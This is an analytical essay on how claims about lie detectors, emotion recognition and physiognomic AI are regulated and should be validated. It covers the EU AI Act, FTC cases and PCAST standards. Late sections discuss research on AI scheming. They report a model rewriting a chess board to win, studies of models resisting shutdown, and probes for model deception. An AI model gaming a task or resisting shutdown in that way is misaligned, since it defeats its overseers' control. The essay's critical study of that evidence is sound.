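According to European Commission guidelines, the ban on inferring emotions at work covers job interviews but not the analysis of text alone, because text isn't biometric data. An employer therefore cannot use software to judge from an applicant's face whether she is nervous, but the ban does not stop it from using software to judge her mood from her emails. It is less clear whether the ban covers software that is supposed to detect lies in a job interview, because the ban mentions only emotions. Lying is not an emotion, although most theories of lie detection depend on the liar feeling one.

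Under the EU AI Act, police and border guards can legally use lie detectors. A system like iBorderCtrl could go on sale if its maker met the rules for high-risk systems. The maker must use suitable and representative data, state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, so a lie detector that is right about three-quarters of the time might qualify if its maker discloses that figure. Makers assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses, but a lie detector that reads faces might need an outside assessor if it also counts as emotion recognition and its maker has not applied official European standards.

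The European standards bodies missed deadlines for those standards in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. By then the bodies had published one standard, on how companies manage quality. The delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus amendments, which postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. The amendments keep the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's press release on the June vote, *AI Act* (2026).

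Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". People who want stricter rules for lie detectors could also object to the delay, because it lets a border agency use one for sixteen more months without having to meet the Act's requirements on data and accuracy.

The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the American law of 1988 has a similar exemption. In both places, the agencies most interested in catching spies face the weakest requirements to show that their tests can do so.

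### The Workado order and what followed

The US Federal Trade Commission polices advertising, so it can act against claims about a detector even when the detector is legal to sell. American advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before making it. The commission therefore has to prove only that the seller had no good reason to say that it works, not that the detector fails.

Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as more than 98 percent accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. According to the FTC's case summary, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company had no adequate evidence for that figure. The model behind the detector had been trained or adjusted for academic writing, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. In testing, the detector correctly classified about 53 percent of the non-academic AI text.

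The FTC quoted the head of its consumer protection bureau as saying that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison may be unfair. Taken literally, the 53 percent is the share of one kind of AI text that the detector flagged. A coin would also flag half of human-written text. The summary does not give the detector's false positive rate, but if it were only 5 percent, the detector would be much better than a coin. The advertised 98 percent would still be wrong, since a detector that misses nearly half of one kind of AI text cannot be 98 percent accurate on all types.

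The FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025 (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, 2025). Workado may not advertise how well any AI detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence, post a description of it online, and write to its customers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years. The terms are sensible, but they bind only one company and include no payment to customers who relied on the detector.

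Two law firms report that the commission has kept bringing cases about exaggerated AI products. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen between 2024 and May 2026. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so the firms must define the cases differently.

The FTC's next case about a detection claim was much simpler than Workado's, because an invented product is easier to prosecute than a real one whose accuracy depends on the text, the threshold and the people tested. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms had sold small businesses a service called Active Listening, which supposedly used AI to pick out useful conversations that phones and other devices overheard. The commission alleged that no such tool existed and that customers got email lists bought from data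 brokers. The firms agreed to pay $930,000, and the FTC (2026) announced the final orders in August.

The Federal Trade Commission is more directly subject to the president's policy than a court is. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a company whose AI could write fake customer reviews, after the White House told it to review orders that burden AI innovation. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had objected to holding a toolmaker responsible for its users' lies. He still wanted to pursue companies that misstate what their AI can do.

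In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed that a developer may be deceiving users if it secretly steers an AI system's answers towards a goal other than accuracy, even to comply with a state law. Its example is a Colorado law on discriminatory outcomes, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). A company that adjusted its scores for job applicants to comply with such a law, without telling employers, could be at risk of a deception claim. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and want the commission to concentrate on protecting consumers. The commission has limited capacity to do that and also police AI accuracy, since only two of its five seats were filled when it voted on the Cox orders,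 according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026).

### Journals and the 2020 open letter

In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that its researchers had built software that could predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were a criminal. The university claimed 80 percent accuracy and no racial bias, and said that Springer Nature would publish a paper on the software. In June the Coalition for Critical Technology released an open letter against the paper, which more than 2,000 researchers and others eventually signed.

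The letter asked Springer to withdraw the paper and asked all publishers to stop printing similar work. It argued that a program trained on arrest and conviction records will reproduce the inequalities of policing and the courts, however accurate it is. Springer replied that it had already rejected the paper after peer review. By that account, peer review had worked and the letter was not needed to stop this paper, but the public had heard the claim from the university before it could hear the reviewers' objections.

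The request to all publishers is harder to judge. Its argument about the labels is sound, and collecting more mugshots would not fix the problem. But a ban on the whole subject could also exclude studies like Goring's, which helped to discredit the idea of a criminal type, or a careful test that photographed everyone in the same way before any arrest. A journal could get most of the benefit by refusing any study that takes its labels from police records and its two groups of pictures from different places. The letter's signatories would reply that such studies make the question seem respectable.

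Springer had missed a similar paper only months earlier, when one of its journals published Hashemi and Hall's work on mugshots. The journal later retracted it, citing the researchers' failure to seek ethical approval. That was a legitimate reason, but the journal did not mention in its notice that the program had probably been telling two kinds of photograph apart.

Journals can also review only the papers that people submit. Wu and Zhang put their paper online without peer review, and Faception does not need to publish a paper to sell software that it says can find terrorists.

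### Testing standards in psychology and medicine

Psychologists have a long-established code for tests, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations publish and last revised in 2014. Its central principle is that evidence supports a particular use of a test's scores, so using the test for something else requires new evidence. Workado would have failed on that principle alone, as would an agency that used studies of mock thefts to justify screening for spies. The code influences courts and psychologists, but a software company that employs no psychologists can ignore it.

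Medical journals use the STARD checklist of what researchers should report when they measure a diagnostic test's accuracy. The 2015 version has 30 items. Researchers should say how they established the right answers, whether the people reading the test already knew them, whether they set the threshold in advance, what they did with inconclusive results, and what happened to everybody who entered the study. Researchers who followed the checklist in a polygraph study would have to report how many cases they dropped because nobody confessed.

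STARD-AI, published in 2025, adds or changes 18 items for AI systems. Researchers following it must report where the data came from, who labelled them and how they were divided between training and testing. The makers of iBorderCtrl would have had to disclose that the same people appeared in both the training and test data when the system scored about 95 percent. Hashemi and Hall would have had to list the sources of their criminal and non-criminal photographs side by side.

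A checklist like this makes a weak study easier to recognise but does not stop anyone from doing one. A 2012 review of diagnostic studies, published nine years after the first version of STARD, found that the studies reported on average about 15 of its 25 items. No editor has to apply STARD to a study of lying, because it was written for medicine.

In the United States and Europe, a company generally has to satisfy medical device rules before it can sell software for reading mammograms. By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado only after customers were already using its AI detector, and an American company can sell a new lie detector without showing anyone its test results.

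## Proposals for what a detection claim must prove

If sellers of lie detectors had to test them before sale, as makers of medical software do, someone would have to decide what counts as passing. Writers on detection claims disagree on what the standard should be. Some would reject certain claims whatever the tests found. Others would ask for proof in stages, better results than existing methods, or more proof as the stakes rise.

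### Refusing the claim

Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, want American lawmakers to ban physiognomic AI, whatever test results a seller has. They mean software that uses people's physical or behavioural characteristics to infer or rank such things as their character, abilities or future prospects. Lawmakers could, for example, declare it unfair and deceptive in itself under consumer law. Otherwise, they argue, officials will have to dispute the evidence for each product separately. That could be slow, as the Workado order binds only one company.

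Stark and Hutson cite a Georgia statute that lets counties ban paid phrenology, along with fortune-telling and astrology. They also reject rules milder than a ban, such as consent notices and human review. They argue that if phrenologists were at work throughout public life, giving each one a supervisor would not address the problem.

Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, make a similar diagnosis but propose better research standards and more expert reviewers instead of a ban. They call the work pseudoscience because researchers treat an accurate program as evidence for a cause without ruling out other explanations. In one of their examples, researchers built a lie detector for remote job interviews, tested it on the four people who had taken part, and took its high accuracy as evidence that faces reveal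 lies.

Stark and Hutson overstate their case when they call such systems "no better at prediction than random number generators or hand-coded scoring", since the classifiers trained on dating photographs did beat chance. But one argument for a ban applies even to software that works, because some tools do more harm the better they work. Andrews and colleagues note that homosexuality was illegal in 63 countries in 2024 and punishable by death in 11 of them. A program that reliably identified gay men would be more dangerous there than one that guessed, so a rule requiring only proof of accuracy would allow the more dangerous program.

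The ban may be too broad, because Stark and Hutson's definition also includes inferring "body composition", which, read literally, might cover software that looks for signs of disease. Lawmakers could easily add an exception. European data protection authorities, whose proposals Stark and Hutson cite with approval, urged a ban on inferring emotions with an exception for some health uses.

The worry that a ban makes today's judgment permanent is harder to answer. In 1989 a New York court excluded DNA evidence because laboratories had no validated way to decide whether two samples matched. Scientists then developed one, and courts now rely on it. Stark and Hutson would reply that no amount of data can justify judging character from appearance, because doing so is unjust and impossible. They have a point that the cases differ, since a drop of blood certainly came from somebody, but nobody has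 shown that people have a criminal nature that a face could reveal.

### Proof in stages

The account of the 1989 case comes from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which reviewed forensic science for President Obama in 2016. PCAST examined methods that compare a crime-scene trace with a suspect's sample, and it separated two questions.

The council described two kinds of validity. Foundational validity means that a method can work. Several groups of researchers must have tested it under conditions like those of its intended use and measured how often it goes wrong. Validity as applied means that the method worked properly in the case at hand. The examiner must have shown in tests that he can use the method, must have followed the procedure, and must not claim more certainty than the studies support.

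PCAST also set rules for the studies. Examiners must not know the right answers, and researchers must fix the design in advance. They should report the highest error rate that their results could reasonably support, not just the rate they observed. If a method makes no mistakes in n independent tests, that upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector makes no mistakes in 100 tests, the upper limit on its error rate is 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After ten tests without a mistake, the limit is 26 percent. By the same formula, a lie detector that judged four new people correctly could still be wrong 53 percent of the time.

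Inconclusive results can also make an error rate misleading. PCAST imagined a method that gave 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Its error rate would be 1 percent if the inconclusive answers were counted, even though every definite answer was wrong.

| Method | PCAST's verdict | What tests showed about false matches |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Valid | Chance matches are extremely rare, and laboratory mistakes are more likely |
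| Fingerprints | Valid | Rate could be as high as 1 in 306 by an FBI study, or 1 in 18 by another laboratory's |
| Matching bullets or cartridges to a gun | Not yet established, with one suitable study | Rate could be as high as 1 in 46 |
| Bite marks | Far from valid | Usually more than 1 in 10 |
| Hairs compared under a microscope | No adequate evidence | DNA contradicted 11 percent of FBI matches |

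A finding of validity covers only the conditions researchers have tested. For mixtures of three people's DNA, PCAST accepted software only where the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent. In the *Gissantaner* case the smallest share was about 7 percent, so by this standard the court needed newer tests than those PCAST had seen.

Forensic organisations replied that experience, training and certification could also establish that a method works. One group pointed out that doctors often treat patients based on experience. PCAST (2017) answered that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, while the law requires an expert witness to use reliable methods. The Department of Justice complained that the council had overlooked many published studies, but when asked to name them, the department eventually said it had none to add.

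The standard is harder to apply outside the crime laboratory. Researchers can fire a gun and know which cartridge came from it, but they cannot create a terrorist to photograph. A company selling software that it claims can spot terrorists might say that the council's tests are impossible to run. The council faced a similar complaint from bite-mark practitioners, who feared that excluding their evidence would hamper prosecutions. It answered that the solution was to develop valid methods, not to admit invalid ones. That seems right for terrorists' faces as well, because a seller has no grounds for a claim that nobody can test.

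A more serious gap is that the council set no minimum accuracy. It judged fingerprint comparison valid even though, based on one study, the false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 18. A method can therefore meet the council's standard and still not be worth using.

### Gain over existing methods

Some researchers who analyse faces judge a program by how much better it predicts than the alternatives. Wang and Kosinski compared their classifier with human judges, and Guenzel and colleagues compared their personality scores with race, attractiveness and educational background. There is a good case for this approach, because employers already judge applicants by their faces, probably badly, and a program could improve on their judgments without being perfect or having a theory behind it.

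Guenzel's team opposes using the scores for hiring, though someone who only wants to predict pay could argue that it doesn't matter whether the scores measure personality. According to Gizmodo's *We’re Doing AI Phrenology Again*, the researchers called reading personality from faces "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form".

The standard also depends on what the program is predicting. Andrews and colleagues describe a woman who arrives at a hospital with nausea, sweating, a tight chest and jaw pain. These are typical signs of a heart attack in women, but doctors often diagnose anxiety instead. A program trained on doctors' past diagnoses would learn to make the same mistake. It would still score well when tested against such diagnoses, and might even show a gain because it reaches the wrong diagnosis faster.

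A defender of this standard can reply that the fault lies in the data used to check the AI's answers. Sublime, who is otherwise severe on these methods, accepts that AI can sometimes improve on a clinician by using information the clinician would not consider. The Swedish breast cancer trial showed such a gain because doctors could confirm each cancer independently of the AI. Researchers who study careers have no such independent check, because the prejudice they would need to rule out also affects pay and promotion.

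### Scaling the proof to the stakes

Andrews and colleagues observe that doctors should be surer of a tumour before recommending brain surgery than of an infection before prescribing antibiotics. PCAST likewise accepted that detectives may follow leads from unproven methods, but that prosecutors must meet a higher standard.

A little algebra makes the idea more exact. Let p be the probability that a flagged person really has the property, A the harm of acting against someone who does not have it, and M the harm of failing to act against someone who does. Acting risks a harm of (1 − p) × A, and doing nothing risks p × M. Acting is therefore the better choice when

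p > A / (A + M)

If dismissing a loyal employee is nine times as bad as keeping a disloyal one, an agency needs to be 90 percent sure that an employee is disloyal before dismissing them. If an extra interview does a hundredth as much harm as missing a spy, about a 1 percent chance that the employee is a spy is enough to justify the interview.

Someone could abuse this formula by naming a large enough disaster, because the required probability falls towards zero as M grows, until almost any suspicion seems to justify action. High stakes can justify acting on a weak test, but not on one that flags guilty and innocent people at the same rate. Such a test leaves p at the base rate, so the agency has no more reason to act against the people it flagged than against anybody else.

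Researchers also dispute whether AI systems scheme, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. Scheming could be catastrophic, but in *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn against treating every hint of it as evidence. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and take the danger seriously, but they think that adjusting one's reading of the evidence to the size of the danger leads to groupthink and confirmation bias. The formula is consistent with their point, because the stakes change A and M but not p. A developer can take precautions against a 1 percent chance of scheming without announcing that its model schemes.

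In practice, this standard is weak because the user of a test decides how to describe the stakes, as officials do when they defend a polygraph test as merely a source of leads. A regulator applying the standard would have to look at what happens to people after the test.

### Is phrenology a fair comparison?

Developers can object, sometimes correctly, that critics use the word "phrenology" to condemn AI by association. Andrews and colleagues list Turnitin among the businesses that have adapted physiognomic methods, although the company is best known for checking students' essays, not analysing faces. The philosopher Catherine Stinson, whom Stark and Hutson quote, expects that explaining what is wrong with such work will achieve more than "simply throwing the name around as an insult".

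Unlike phrenologists, AI researchers also hold back part of their data and score the program on cases it has never seen. Combe could always explain Raphael's skull afterwards, but developers cannot explain away a program's score on 1,000 new photographs. This is an improvement, and Andrews and colleagues do not dispute that the programs they criticise are accurate on unseen pictures. They argue that accuracy does not settle what the program has found. Held-back photographs usually contain the same confounds as the rest.

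A face can sometimes indicate a medical condition. Some chromosomal conditions, such as Down syndrome, affect facial appearance, and a blood test can confirm the diagnosis. One study that Andrews and colleagues examine tried to detect autism, among other things, from photographs gathered online. Everyone in its published examples of autism appeared to have a chromosomal condition, and Andrews and colleagues suspect that the researchers simply used the results of image searches. Autism itself has no known effect on the face, so the program may have detected real signs of a chromosomal condition and mislabelled them as autism.

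Some face-reading researchers have also responded to criticism with better experiments. In 2024 Kosinski, Wang and a colleague tried to predict people's political views from photographs taken under controlled conditions, with instructions on how to hold the chin. The correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The predictive features were the eyebrows, nostrils, lips and jaw. Andrews and colleagues reply that these parts seem to change when a head tips forward, and suggest holding the head still with a bite bar, which participants grip with their teeth. This dispute is much healthier than Combe's with his critics because an experiment could settle it.

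The comparison with physiognomy, phrenology and the polygraph is fair for particular claims rather than for AI in general. It fits best where a developer infers a hidden trait from a correlation without testing the steps between them.

### Claims about what AI can do

The same problem affects claims about AI's own abilities. Researchers usually support these claims with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is an outward sign that is supposed to reveal a hidden property, such as the ability to reason.

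For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 percent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was named for, and 16 percent used statistics to check whether differences between models might be due to chance. Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so these figures are approximate. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference.

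Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of maths problems, a generally valid test of school maths. Its makers also presented it as a way to study reasoning, but solving the problems takes reading and arithmetic as well. Models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions or close variants had appeared in their training data.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a method from psychology to check what AI benchmarks measure. Different benchmarks for mathematical reasoning should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with benchmarks for unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 benchmarks. The checks would also suit lie detectors. Two detectors that work in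 different ways should flag the same people, and their scores should not follow a measure of nervousness.

Summerfield and colleagues see a different precedent in the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange.

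Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming often relies on striking anecdotes and lacks control conditions. One study reported that models cheat at chess. Its evidence was good for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, but its definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones. In other studies, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions, one of which is to shut down, and treat its wavering as resistance. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether the model wavers as much over a harmless choice, such as one between two desserts.

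They concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI is improving so fast that a study with every possible control might come out too late to matter. A single success can prove an ability, since a model that writes a correct proof can write that proof, whatever it scores on a benchmark. A claim that a model tends to deceive people needs more evidence, including how often it deceives them and what it does when deception would gain it nothing.

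### One claim under each standard

Suppose a company sells employers software that analyzes video interviews and "detects deception with 90% accuracy". The company tested the software on 200 volunteers who were not in its training data. It told half of them to lie about their work history, and the software correctly classified 90 of the 100 liars and 90 of the 100 truthful people.

Stark and Hutson would reject the product without looking at these results, because it judges people's honesty by their faces and behaviour.

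Under PCAST's standard, the claim would be unproven, though not rejected. Ten false alarms among 100 truthful people mean that the false positive rate could reasonably be as high as 16 percent. The seller ran the only study, and the volunteers had no job to lose. Until other groups had tested the software on people more like real applicants, the company could say only that the software flagged 90 of 100 volunteers who had been told to lie.

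Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 50 of them lie about something important. At the advertised rates, the software flags 45 liars and 95 honest people. But the employer also phones universities and former employers, and those calls expose 40 of the liars. If the software does equally well on the other ten, it finds nine more. Of the 104 people whom only the software flags, about one in 12 is lying.

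Whether that is good enough depends on what the employer does next. If it asks those 104 people for a document, and an unnecessary request does a fiftieth as much harm as hiring a liar, a 2 percent chance that each person is lying is enough to justify asking. The actual chance, one in 12, is well above that, and would still be at a false positive rate of 16 percent. If the employer rejects them, and rejecting an honest applicant does as much harm as hiring a liar, the chance needs to be 50 percent.

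| Standard | Verdict on the software | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Ban it | Nothing the company could measure |
| Proof in stages | Unproven | Independent studies of people like real applicants |
| Gain over existing methods | Nine more liars caught, with 95 honest people flagged | A trial showing what it adds to the employer's own checks |
| Proof scaled to the stakes | Tolerable for choosing whom to ask for a document, not for rejecting people | A different use, or much stronger evidence |

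All the calculations assume that the software works as well on applicants as it did on volunteers. PCAST's standard would require the company to test that assumption.

The verdicts change if the same words describe a probe for detecting deception by a language model. Stark and Hutson's ban would not apply, because the probe does not examine a human body. Under PCAST's standard, a probe tested on models that researchers had told to lie would be unproven for models that deceive without being told to. The probe's gain would depend on whether it caught lies that a second model missed when reading the first model's written reasoning. Under the scaled standard, a developer might reasonably use the probe to choose which conversations a person should review, but not to certify that the model is honest. The first use is close to the weak hope for lie detectors.
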